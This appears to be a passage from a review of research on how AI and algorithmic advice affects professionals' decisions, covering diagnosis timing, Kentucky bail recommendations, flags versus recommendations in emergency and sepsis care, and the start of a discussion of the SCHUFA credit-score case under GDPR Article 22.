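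GPT-4's tendency to repeat physicians' diagnoses may also have contributed. Advice that keeps most of a person's answer and adds to it is easier to follow than advice that contradicts it. Neither study varied these features separately, so this is a guess. Giving physicians the same synthesis from a system without access to their answers could test this.

### Wrong advice about simulated defendants

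Because the AI in the physician trial was usually helpful, the trial provides little evidence about over-reliance. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, deliberately gave people wrong advice. Their participants, who assessed the guilt of fictional defendants, were members of an online panel rather than practising judges. Only 12 of the 150 in the first experiment reported any work or study related to justice.

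Each participant read witness statements that pointed clearly towards guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low, and in one of the three cases its rating contradicted the statements. The advice-first group saw this rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave a judgment on a separate screen. The judgment-first group gave a judgment before seeing the rating and confirming or changing it.

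In the case with wrong advice, 66% of participants who judged first were right before they saw the rating, compared with 37% of those who saw the rating before judging. Wrong advice clearly made people's judgments worse, but this comparison does not show that judging first protects the final decision, because the judgment-first group had not yet received the advice.

After the participants who judged first saw the wrong rating, their accuracy fell to 43%, which was not significantly better than the 34% of advice-first participants who were right when they confirmed or changed the rating. A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases had a similar result. Participants who judged first gave better initial judgments, but after seeing the wrong ratings, 31% of them were right in all three affected cases, compared with 30% of the advice-first group.

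Few participants adopted the AI's wrong rating (25 of 150 in the first experiment). The other wrong answers must have been "medium", because participants could choose only a high, medium or low probability of guilt. This means that 32 of the 74 people in the judgment-first group and 35 of the 76 in the advice-first group chose "medium". Many participants evidently responded to the conflict by choosing the middle rating, which, in a case with clear evidence, reflects neither the AI's assessment nor a confident judgment of their own.

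These participants gave up correct judgments much more readily than the radiologists did. Expertise is one likely reason, since a radiologist with nine years' experience has better grounds to trust their provisional reading than a layperson has to trust their verdict. Agudo and colleagues justified using laypeople by citing earlier work in which laypeople and professionals behaved alike on justice tasks, but that similarity may not hold here.

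Agudo and colleagues modelled their screen on RisCanvi, a system that estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see its rating first and can confirm or change it. The researchers cite a report that officials disagree with the rating only 3.2% of the time, far less often than the laboratory participants disagreed with a plainly wrong rating. The officials work under mostly different conditions, such as cases without an obvious answer and a second person who must approve any change, so the gap cannot be attributed to timing alone.

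### The case for judging first

A diagnosis made without the AI is separate evidence. Suppose a physician misses a condition in 20 of 100 patients who have it, and an AI system misses it in 10. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss it in only about two patients, and they will disagree on another 26, which shows that someone should look again. If the physician adopts the AI's answer, all 10 of its errors go unnoticed.

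Judging first may also make people more willing to disagree with the AI. The radiologists' results suggest this, as does an experiment on food choices by Buçinca and colleagues, which Agudo and colleagues describe. Participants who decided for themselves before seeing wrong AI advice followed it less often. Researchers call this kind of design cognitive forcing because it makes people think as they decide, and *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) notes that its advocates also hope it will help users learn.

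Patients also seem to prefer that doctors make their own assessment before consulting the AI. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, asked members of the German public to imagine consultations with an eye doctor. In the second of their two experiments, with 570 people, trust in the decision averaged 5.35 out of 7 when the doctor gave an assessment before consulting the AI, 5.17 when there was no AI, and 4.87 when the doctor looked at the AI's suggested diagnosis alongside the images.

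Timing made no difference when the AI only highlighted features of the images without suggesting a diagnosis. Participants' comments suggest this was because they worried about a wrong diagnosis from the AI biasing the doctor. Willingness to follow the doctor's advice varied less than trust did. The participants were mostly young part-time students, and their ratings do not measure the doctors' own sense of ownership.

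An independent first reading may also protect a physician who later faces blame. Schaffernak and colleagues describe a study in which laypeople considered a fictional malpractice case where a physician had rejected correct AI advice. Participants penalised the physician more if he or she had read the scan only with the advice visible. A physician who has recorded an unaided judgment can at least show that the disagreement came from examining the scan.

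### The case against it

The benefits of an independent judgment depend on how the professional responds to disagreement with the AI. In the example of the 100 patients, the 26 disagreements help only if the physician takes them seriously, and the radiologists revised about one in 20 of their conflicting answers. A professional entrenched in their own answer will reject correct advice along with wrong advice. When the AI is more accurate than the professional, this can cause more errors than it prevents.

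Clinicians do not always defer to advice they see before making their own diagnosis. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists reviewed mammogram readings already made by an AI system or a colleague. The odds that they would overturn an incorrect reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI. The study compared AI with human advice and did not vary when the radiologists saw it.

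Evidence from laypeople is also mixed. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration*, Introzzi found that people relied on the AI to a similar degree, and improved by a similar amount, whether they estimated prices before seeing the AI's estimate or saw it from the start. Fogliato and colleagues also mention their earlier experiment with lay participants, in which order had no detectable effect.

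A more practical objection to diagnosing first is that it may take longer. The judgment-first physicians took an average of 688 seconds per case and the advice-first group 631, a difference that could be due to chance. After Everett and colleagues removed six participants who had not followed the instructions, the judgment-first average rose to 723 seconds and the difference became statistically significant. A guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* (2023), reports that radiologists read chest scans faster when they see computer-aided detection results from the start, but perform marginally worse.

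Busy professionals may also treat the first judgment as a formality. In the veterinary study, the slider for estimating the likelihood of a finding started at 0%, and about three-quarters of the recorded estimates stayed there. The researchers could not tell whether the radiologists were sure that those findings were absent or had not bothered to move the slider. A physician who enters a quick guess to reveal the AI's answer has met the requirement to judge first but may form her real opinion only after reading the advice.

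## A risk level with and without a recommended action: Kentucky bail judges

When police in Kentucky arrest someone, a judge usually sets bail over the phone. Within 24 hours of the person's arrival in jail, an officer from the state's pretrial service calls the judge and describes the defendant and the alleged offence, and the judge decides in a few minutes. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) covers a period when the officer could also tell the judge whether an algorithm rated the defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law added a recommended action for most defendants. The algorithm and the timing of the call stayed the same, so the change made it possible to study the effect of adding a recommendation when judges could already get the risk level.

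The judges were deciding whether to release defendants in real cases. Albright measured how often they followed the law's recommendation, which is a form of reliance. The data came from court records, and nobody asked the judges how responsible they felt for the decisions or whether they regarded them as their own.

### What the law added

The algorithm was a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions for estimating the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again before trial. A new charge while another case was pending added seven points, for example, and a previous felony conviction added one. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Judges heard the level but not the score.

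The law recommended that judges require no money from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants but made no recommendation for high-risk ones. Judges could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason, and a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. Defendants who cannot pay bail stay in jail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a Kentucky man who could not pay bail of $7,500 in 2018 and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

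Turning a risk prediction into a recommendation requires deciding how much risk is acceptable, and the Kentucky legislature accepted far more than judges had. It recommended no money bail for the low and moderate levels, which covered about 90% of cases. Before the law, judges had required no money in only 32% of cases. Albright calculates that a recommendation matching the judges' existing practice would have covered only scores below 4. The legislature could have set that threshold without changing how defendants were scored.

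### Comparisons over time and at the cut-off

High-risk defendants received no recommendation before or after June 2011. Albright compared them with low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, using about 131,000 first bail decisions made between March 2011 and June 2013. The change in decisions for high-risk defendants suggests how decisions for the other two groups would have changed without a recommendation, as long as nothing else affected the groups differently at the same time.

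The share of decisions that required no money ("lenient" decisions) rose from 31% by about 15 percentage points (an increase of about 50%) among low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. There was no similar rise among high-risk defendants. Lenient decisions became more common at every score from 0 to 13, including scores at which most defendants already received them.

The law also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, which could have changed the mix of defendants reaching judges. Albright removed those offences from the data. A remaining weakness is that the records cover less than three months before the law, because the scoring method had changed in March.

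A second comparison covers only defendants near the cut-off between moderate and high risk. Defendants with 13 and 14 points have almost the same predicted risk, but after June 2011 judges received a recommendation only for those with 13. Judges were then 12.7 percentage points more likely to be lenient to defendants with 13 points than to those with 14.

The recommendation cannot explain all of that gap, because the risk level also changes from moderate to high at a score of 14, and defendants just above the cut-off are more likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences already existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points, roughly a 40% increase over the 16% rate of lenient decisions for defendants who scored 14.

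### How much the recommendation contributed

The law also required officers to state the risk level during the call, which had previously been optional. Some of the increase in lenient decisions may therefore have come from judges who were hearing the prediction for the first time.

To estimate how often judges had already been using the risk levels, Albright compared defendants on either side of the cut-off between low and moderate risk. These defendants received no recommendation before the law and the same one after it, so only their risk level differed.

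| Cut-off | Difference in advice after the law | Gap in lenient decisions before | Gap after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate (5 and 6 points) | Risk level | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |
| Moderate to high (13 and 14 points) | Risk level and recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |

Before the law, the gap between low and moderate risk was already 7.9 points, or 80% of its later size. It should have been much smaller if judges had rarely heard the levels. Albright concludes that judges had been using the levels in about 80% of cases.

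The other 20% of cases could account for part of the 6.2-point change at the higher cut-off. If the label "high" caused the whole 6.5-point gap before the law, but judges used the labels in only 80% of cases, the label's full effect would be 6.5/0.8, or about 8.1 points. Using the labels in the remaining 20% of cases would then add 1.6 points, leaving 4.6 points of the change for the recommendation. Albright therefore estimates that the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 4.6 to 6.2 points, or 30–40%, for defendants near the cut-off.

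The 30–40% range allows for uncertainty about how judges had used the labels, but not for random variation in the data. It also assumes that judges consulted the levels equally often at both cut-offs. The estimates from before the law are imprecise because that period was short. The range is therefore a best estimate, and the true figure could fall outside it.

Albright also looked at defendants whose low risk was obvious without an algorithm. They faced only misdemeanour charges, which are less serious than felonies, and had a risk score of zero, meaning no previous convictions, missed court dates or pending cases. Lenient decisions in this group rose by about 15 percentage points from 66%. Since judges would have learned little from the prediction itself, this is probably the clearest evidence that the recommendation influenced them beyond informing them of the risk.

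### The cost of a visible error

Albright suggests that a recommendation changed the consequences judges would face for an error, as well as telling them about risk. If it had only told them about risk, it should have changed little for judges who already knew the risk level. The public can see that a decision went wrong when a judge requires no money and the defendant commits a crime, but nobody can find out whether a defendant kept in jail would have stayed out of trouble.

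An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a visible error does 40 units of damage to a judge's reputation, and she counts keeping someone in jail as a harm of 10 units. Suppose also, for simplicity, that everyone who receives money bail stays in jail. She is lenient when the risk times 40 is less than 10, so she accepts any risk below 25%.

The legislature then recommends leniency. If the defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that she followed the recommendation, so her penalty for the error falls to 25. Her threshold for setting money bail rises to 10/25, or 40%. She would previously have set money bail for a defendant with a 30% risk, because the expected penalty for leniency was 12. It is now 7.5, so she releases him without money bail, even though her forecast of his risk is still 30%.

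Albright's full model also allows for defendants who can pay. If only half of those given money bail stay in jail, the expected cost of requiring money falls from 10 to 5, and the thresholds become 12.5% and 20%. The defendant at 30% then receives money bail with or without the recommendation. The number of decisions the recommendation changes depends on how many defendants fall between the two thresholds.

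Albright says the recommendation reduces judges' "liability", but the model concerns their reputations, not legal liability. Albright told McKay that the legislature may take some of the blame for a lenient decision. Albright also cites a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang in which judges became harsher after police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. Fear of publicity could explain that result, but the result does not show that a recommendation reduces the fear.

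### Preferences that depend on the recommendation

Economic theory had already suggested that advice could work this way. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, modelled a person who chooses between a safe action, such as detention, and a risky one, such as release. An algorithm recommends one of them, and the person also has information that the algorithm lacks, such as how a defendant answers questions in court.

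In most models of advice, a recommendation affects a decision only by changing what the person believes about the risk. McLaughlin and Spiess add a personal penalty for making an error against the recommendation. The recommendation can then also change the person's preferences, meaning how heavily they weigh each kind of error, and so change the decision even if their estimate of the risk stays the same.

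The extra penalty for an error that goes against a recommendation could be institutional, such as an audit, a malpractice claim or public criticism. It could also come from loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one values an equal gain. If people treat the recommended action as their starting point, a worse result than that action would have produced feels like a loss.

Without a recommendation, the model's threshold for release is:

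threshold = cost of needless detention / (cost of needless detention + cost of mistaken release)

This differs slightly from Albright's rule because detention counts as an error only if the defendant would have behaved well. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the judge's loss is 10 for a needless detention and 30 for a mistaken release, and that loss aversion doubles the loss for any error made against the recommendation.

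| Recommendation | Cost of needless detention | Cost of mistaken release | Release if risk is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| Release | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| Detain | 10 | 60 | 14% |

If the judge estimates a defendant's risk at 30%, the judge releases the defendant only if the algorithm recommends release. At 20%, the judge releases the defendant if there is no recommendation, but detains them if the algorithm recommends detention.

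In both Albright's example and this one, a recommendation to release raises the threshold from 25% to 40%, but for different reasons. In Albright's, the judge has less to lose from a mistaken release because the legislature shares the blame. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a mistaken release is as bad for the judge as before, but the judge becomes more reluctant to detain someone needlessly against the advice.

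McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that institutions may not punish needless detention much, since nobody sees how a detained person would have behaved. So if fear of blame explains the Kentucky result, Albright's version fits it better. The loss-aversion version can apply even when nobody else sees the error, because the judge's own reluctance is enough.

The model implies that people will follow recommendations too closely. A judge may notice something reassuring about a defendant and still detain him because the algorithm recommended detention. In extreme cases, decisions can be worse than with no recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that designers give a recommendation less often if people are reluctant to override it, or withhold advice in borderline cases.

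That conclusion assumes that the designer and the decision-maker otherwise agree about how serious each kind of error is. If they disagree, closer adherence to the advice may serve the designer's aims, as McLaughlin and Spiess note. Kentucky seems to be such a case, because the legislature wanted judges to be much more lenient than they were. Whether the law improved decisions depends partly on whether the legislature or the judges had weighed detention against misconduct better. Albright's results cover only the bail decisions, not what defendants did afterwards.

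### Other explanations for the change

The evidence is mostly against the explanation that judges were simply paying more attention to risk. Greater attention should have widened the gap between low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, but that gap grew by only two points, which could be due to chance. It should also have made judges stricter with high-risk defendants, but the rate of lenient decisions for that group barely changed, though it was already too low to fall much.

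Judges might also infer from a recommendation what a risk level means. "Moderate" means riskier than "low" but doesn't specify a probability, so a judge could have taken the law as a sign that moderate-risk defendants were safer than she had thought. In that case, her forecast would have changed after all. This could explain some decisions near the upper cut-off, but it is less convincing for defendants with no record who faced minor charges.

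Deference to the legislature is harder to rule out, because a judge who defers would make the same decisions as one who wants protection from blame. She may believe that elected lawmakers should decide how much risk the public accepts, and follow their recommendation even if nobody would blame her for an error. Deference had limits, though. Even after the rise, judges required money from roughly half of the defendants for whom the law recommended otherwise. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the median Kentucky judge overrode the recommendation about two-thirds of the time.

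The recommendation may also have worked as a default, an option that takes effect unless someone acts to change it. After the law, a judge had to give a reason for requiring money, which she had not had to do before. McLaughlin and Spiess consider this possibility in a variant of their model in which any departure from the advice has a fixed cost, whether or not it proves to be an error. With the invented costs of 10 and 30, a fixed cost of 6 raises the threshold from 25% to (10 + 6)/40, or 40%. Saying "flight risk" takes almost no effort, but a judge making many quick decisions may still take the easier option.

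The results for obviously low-risk defendants have more than one possible explanation. A judge who required money from such a person may have feared the small chance of a scandal, or may have been following a habit that the new law interrupted. In the abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website, Albright writes only that the results are consistent with recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions", which covers the effort of giving a reason as well as the risk of blame.

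Later events in Kentucky complicate the explanation based on blame. An earlier study of the same law by the legal scholar Megan Stevenson, described by The Intercept (2020), found that the rate of release without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law, but more than half of the initial effect had disappeared by early 2016. If the law protected judges from blame, its effect should have lasted unless they came to doubt that protection. Habit or weakening pressure from administrators seems to explain a fading effect more easily. But the comparison is imperfect because Kentucky replaced the checklist with another tool in July 2013, just after Albright's data end.

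As with the physician's scans, changing what other people can see would help separate these explanations. A recommendation that only the judge could see could not protect her from blame, but it could still work as a default if she had to give a reason for overriding it.

### Protection from blame and ownership

Interviews with judges elsewhere suggest that the idea of protection from blame is realistic. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges from four large urban US courts and observed hearings in one of them. Several feared news coverage if a defendant they released harmed someone. One admitted that he sometimes cited the risk score to justify a decision that a victim opposed.

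Judges cited a score when it helped them defend a decision, but when it did not, they said they were deciding "despite" it and gave their own assessment of the case. Esthappan argues that judges could shift accountability to the tool by following it, and that they faced no political consequences for harsh decisions that went against a score. These courts used different tools from Kentucky's, and the interviews took place more than a decade after Kentucky's law changed. The interviews are also about how judges justify decisions to others, which may not match how responsible they feel.

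A judge who uses a score in this way may feel that the decision is entirely her own, because she has already decided what to do and the score gives her a reason the public will accept. Albright cites a report of a different attitude among judges in New York, who said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to. They publicly disowned the decision, though some may privately have agreed with it.

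Two Kentucky judges could therefore release the defendant at 30% for opposite reasons. One may always have thought he should go home, but required money from defendants like him because she feared bad publicity. The recommendation lets her act on her own judgment, so she may feel more ownership of the decision. The other may think he should stay in jail and release him only because the legislature recommends it, so she may regard the decision as the legislature's. Court records would show the same change for both. To distinguish them, a researcher would have to ask each judge what she would have decided without the recommendation and whom she would hold responsible if the defendant committed a crime.

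## Flags or instructions in emergency decisions

Kentucky introduced its recommendations for all judges at once, so Albright had to estimate their effect by comparing groups of defendants. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned the wording of advice. Their online experiment involved 516 non-experts and 438 clinicians from hospitals in the United States and Canada.

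Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, all about men in a mental health emergency. For each call, they chose between sending medical help and contacting the police. The researchers told them to call the police only if they believed the man might turn violent. A violent man may hurt the medical crew, while a police response may endanger a man who is not violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described the man as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

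One group of participants had no AI advice. The others saw a language model's output, worded as either a recommendation or a flag. The recommendation to call the police read "our model thinks you should call for police help", while the flag read "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence". Participants in the flag groups saw no flag on calls where the other wording would have recommended medical help. Neither wording stopped anyone from choosing the other service, unlike an alert that blocks an order.

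Some participants received advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. It suggested police help much more often for African-American and Muslim men, while the unbiased version suggested it equally often for all groups. The researchers needed only 2,000 short example sentences to produce this bias in GPT-2, an early language model.

### Biased advice in two wordings

The table shows the clinicians' results as odds ratios, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio above 1 means clinicians chose to call the police more often. For example, if clinicians called the police for 30% of white men, a ratio of 1.54 would mean they called the police for about 40% of African-American men.

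| Advice | African-American men, compared with white men | Muslim men, compared with men whose religion was not mentioned | Calls where the AI suggested police, compared with other calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 (0.60–1.17) | 0.85 (0.60–1.20) | – |
| Unbiased recommendation | 0.72 (0.50–1.04) | 0.98 (0.67–1.44) | 2.74 (1.76–4.25) |
| Biased recommendation | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) | 1.49 (1.01–2.21) | 2.82 (1.81–4.40) |
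| Unbiased flag | 0.99 (0.69–1.41) | 1.01 (0.70–1.47) | 1.57 (1.04–2.38) |
| Biased flag | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) | 0.79 (0.53–1.18) | 0.87 (0.57–1.33) |

Without advice, clinicians were no more likely to call the police for African-American or Muslim men than for other men. Biased recommendations made them significantly more likely to call the police for both groups, but biased flags did not. Non-experts showed the same pattern, so clinical experience did not clearly protect against biased recommendations.

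The summaries stated race and religion outright. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that a subtler cue, such as a name or an accent, might have revealed participants' existing biases.

They also analysed each group separately, which does not test whether flags and recommendations differed. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that biased flags and biased recommendations differed significantly in their effect on decisions about Muslim men, but not about African-American men. The difference in reliance (2.82 compared with 0.87) is much clearer.

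### What remains to be decided after a flag

A clinician who sees the flag still has to judge whether the man described in the summary is likely to become violent, and whether the danger justifies sending the police. The recommendation already includes both judgments. As with the Kentucky recommendations, the second is partly a value judgment because it depends on how much risk is acceptable.

Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, argues that recommendations threaten ownership because they already contain judgments about what to aim for and which costs to accept. In his philosophical account, a decision belongs to a person if it reflects her own value judgments. If she follows a recommendation without understanding and endorsing the judgments in it, the decision is less hers, even if she happens to share them. She could still own the decision if she knew what trade-off the recommendation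 made and agreed with it, or could adjust it to match her own values.

Zeiser's account concerns whose values a decision expresses, which may not match how far the person feels the decision is their own. A clinician could feel that a decision was entirely hers without noticing that the program had weighed the risks for her.

A flag also depends on value judgments. Zeiser points out that developers make these judgments when they decide what a system should detect and which data to use. Developers must also choose how high the risk of violence has to be before a flag appears. If the flag appears at a 10% risk, a clinician who assumes it means "probably violent" will call the police more often than she would if she knew the threshold.

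The flag also left participants less to decide than many descriptive outputs would. In Zeiser's example, a program classifies a mole as potentially cancerous, and the doctor can remove the mole, monitor it or forgo treatment. The hotline participants had only two options and a rule connecting violence to the police. Surprisingly, leaving out such a short step made a large difference to their choices.

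### Whether participants considered the flags or ignored them

People who ignore a biased flag make the same decisions as people who consider it and reject it. The results for unbiased advice help distinguish the two groups, because participants who ignored all flags should have ignored the unbiased ones too.

The non-experts may have ignored the flags. Their odds of calling the police were only 1.18 times as high when the unbiased model flagged a call, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the biased flags had no detectable effect. Their decisions stayed unbiased, but they might have been unbiased without the AI too.

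Clinicians responded to unbiased flags, with odds 1.57 times as high, but not to biased ones. This fits Adam and colleagues' view that a flag leaves clinicians room to use their own judgment. They suggest that clinicians may have found it unreasonable to call the police as often as the biased model implied. However, the difference between clinicians' responses to the two kinds of flag is only borderline significant, and each clinician saw only one kind. The study also does not report how many decisions were correct, so it cannot show whether clinicians followed the flags that deserved attention.

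The comparison of wordings was also uneven, because participants given recommendations saw an instruction on every call, either to send medical help or to call the police, while those given flags saw a warning on only some calls. Some of the stronger reliance on recommendations may therefore come from the explicit advice to send medical help, rather than from greater obedience to advice to call the police.

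Other evidence suggests that doctors can also rely too much on descriptive output. Digital Health Insights reports on a July 2026 study in which medical professionals assessed a treatment for a fictitious disease. An AI had wrongly labelled the patients as more or less sensitive to the treatment. The labels recommended no action, but doctors still tended to trust them over contradictory results.

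### Trauma decisions against the clock

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether recommendations improve on organised information when clinicians have very little time. They first surveyed 19 physicians at a children's hospital about a system to help them decide on blood transfusions. Seventeen wanted the system to recommend treatments, and 15 wanted it to show the probability that the patient needed a transfusion. In later interviews, one physician said that a "medium risk" label would leave them asking "is it recommended, or is it not?"

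The main experiment involved 35 clinicians from six US hospital systems. Twenty worked in surgery, ten in emergency medicine and five in critical care, and many were still in training. They assessed 12 simulated cases based on injured children the hospital had treated. For each case, they listened to a spoken report of about 90 seconds, then had 30 seconds to finish deciding whether the child needed a blood transfusion, brain surgery or other urgent treatment. The researchers analysed the decisions about transfusion and brain surgery, and chose cases in which at least one of these decisions was a close call.

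Each clinician worked through three cases without AI support and three with a display that organised the findings as the report mentioned them, highlighting abnormal results and changes over time. In the other six cases, the same display also showed risk predictions and recommendations once the report had ended. The researchers simulated the AI so that three of the 12 recommendations each clinician received were wrong. They told the clinicians that the system could make mistakes, but not how often.

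The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with information and recommendations as with no support (confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). Information alone produced no significant improvement, but the two displays did not differ significantly from each other. The study therefore provides good evidence that the full display helped, but not that the recommendations in particular did.

The timing of the answers is another reason for caution. The table shows how often final answers were correct, by when participants chose them.

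| Support | Chosen during the report | Chosen after the report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 55% |
| Information | 55% | 65% |
| Information and recommendations | 64% | 68% |

The recommendations appeared only after the report, so they cannot have directly influenced the answers participants chose during it. Yet those answers were correct more often in cases with recommendations than in cases with information alone. Part of this gap may arise because the second column includes people who changed a wrong answer after seeing a recommendation. The rest could be due to chance or differences between the cases.

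Participants also missed the recommendation in 134 of 408 decisions because they had moved on to the next case before it appeared. Neither display made them measurably faster or slower. Showing recommendations earlier might save time, but the system would have to base them on less information about the patient. Mastrianni and colleagues cite an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues in which non-experts under time pressure answered faster, with similar accuracy, when they saw recommendations before making their own decision.

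### Right and wrong recommendations

Wrong recommendations misled few clinicians. In 71 decisions, a wrong recommendation appeared while the participant was still working on the case, and 34 of the final answers were wrong. But in 26 of those 34, the participant had already chosen the wrong answer before seeing the recommendation. Two people switched from a right answer to a wrong one, and six gave a wrong first answer after seeing the recommendation. The advice could therefore have caused at most eight of the 34 errors, although the traditional measure of over-reliance would count them all.

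When participants had chosen a wrong answer and then saw a correct recommendation, they kept their answer 51 times and corrected it 15 times. Overall, accuracy did not differ significantly between decisions with right and wrong recommendations. As with the flags, this could mean that clinicians judged the advice well or that they paid it little attention.

Their comments suggest that both happened. Eighteen participants said they had considered the recommendations, and 12 said they had ignored them. An emergency physician valued a conflicting recommendation, even when it was wrong, because it "forces me to stop and think". A senior surgeon found disagreement with the system "discomfiting" and said it led to second-guessing.

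### Authority and liability

The clinicians' concerns about authority mostly involved what would happen if they ignored a recommendation. Some worried that colleagues could distrust them or that they could face legal consequences. One surgical trainee expected to be "more afraid to go against what the AI says" in a real emergency, because the trainee would assume the system had learned from the best standard of care. Another trainee thought overriding the advice would be difficult but possible, since physicians already use their judgment when they disagree with test results.

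Mastrianni and colleagues argue that a recommendation can reduce clinicians' authority without reducing their responsibility. If overriding it makes a lawsuit more likely, a physician has less freedom to choose but remains legally liable for the choice. They recommend that hospitals set out clinicians' authority and legal protection, including how these apply to different team members, before adopting such tools.

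### Recommendations that physicians improved

A newer experiment complicates the idea that less prescriptive advice is safer. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave each of 228 US critical care physicians four to six difficult written cases of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. For each patient, the physicians chose a combination of fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure. Some saw the single treatment that the AI associated with the lowest risk of death. Others saw two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Each physician also decided one case without AI advice.

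In 56% of decisions with a single recommendation, physicians chose one of the treatments that an expert panel had rated highest. The figure was 48% with options to consider, 43% with options to avoid and 47% without advice. Only the difference between the single recommendation and the options to avoid was significant. The AI performed poorly on these cases, and physicians who always followed its single recommendation would have chosen a top-rated treatment only 32% of the time.

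They did better partly by adapting its advice. When the recommendation was poor, they tended to choose a neighbouring treatment, for example keeping the suggested fluids but changing the drugs. When it was good, they chose neighbouring treatments less often than physicians without advice. For a woman with a kidney infection, seeing the recommendation raised by 24 percentage points the share of physicians who planned to add a drug only if fluids failed. The AI could not have proposed that plan, because it did not consider conditional treatments.

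The physicians did not always recognise poor advice. They chose the exact treatment recommended in 27% of decisions, compared with 8% without advice. This increase was not significantly smaller when the recommendation was poor. The researchers added the analysis of adapted treatments after collecting the data, so it was exploratory.

These results do not contradict the hotline experiment, because advice on which options to avoid still refers to treatments, whereas a violence flag describes the patient. The sepsis physicians also chose among 14 to 16 treatments, so they could accept part of a recommendation and change the rest, while the hotline participants could only accept or reject a recommendation. A recommendation may leave more room for judgment when there are many possible actions.

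In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, the clinicians who found a sepsis system most useful treated its output as evidence to consider alongside their own assessment. A physician who adapts a recommendation in this way may feel strong ownership of the resulting plan, even though the plan would count as an override in a simple tally.

Sivaraman and colleagues asked physicians how the AI had influenced their thinking, which relates more closely to ownership than reliance does. Those who saw a single recommendation more often said it had given them an initial plan or made them second-guess the plan they had. One participant spent longer on a patient because it felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". A sense of being watched might make physicians feel more accountable for a decision but less free to treat it as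 their own.

### When to name the action

Recommending an action is most useful when the advice is right, it arrives before the clinician decides, and she has too little time to work out what a warning implies. The trauma experiment supports this only in part, because the recommendations often came too late and their separate effect is uncertain. A flag leaves the clinician to work out what to do, which gives her a chance to notice that a warning does not fit the patient but also more opportunity to dismiss a sound one. In the hotline experiment, unbiased flags influenced clinicians less than unbiased recommendations did.

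*Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (2024) describes a system that shows doctors predicted outcomes instead of recommended treatments, citing evidence that prescriptive advice biases decisions more than descriptive advice does. This design makes most sense when doctors have time to interpret the prediction and patients may reasonably prefer different treatments.

Neither the hotline study nor the trauma study reports asking participants whether they regarded their decisions as their own or how responsible they felt for them. A flag might preserve more ownership than an instruction because the clinician has to decide what to do about it. But physicians interviewed for the trauma study worried about the legal consequences of disagreeing with the system if its risk predictions or recommendations became part of the patient's record. A clinician who expects to have to justify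 not acting on a recorded flag may feel almost as much pressure to act as she would after an instruction.

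## Recommendation or decision: two legal tests and a vignette experiment

Companies that sell scoring or diagnostic software often describe its output as information or a recommendation, and say that the customer makes the decision. The description matters because some legal duties apply only to whoever decides. Courts and regulators in Europe and the United States have not treated it as decisive. In Europe, a credit score can itself count as a decision if lenders follow it closely enough. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers, among other things, whether medical software lets a professional check the basis for its advice. Neither test depends on whether professionals feel that a decision is their own.

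### A credit score that counted as a decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that supplies lenders and other businesses with information about people's creditworthiness. It groups each person with others who share certain characteristics, and uses the group's past behaviour to estimate how likely that person is to, for example, repay a loan. The resulting score is a prediction and does not include a recommendation on whether to lend.

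The dispute in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), began when a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it calculated scores, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint, and she appealed to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

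Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. People subject to such a decision are also entitled to meaningful information about the logic behind it.

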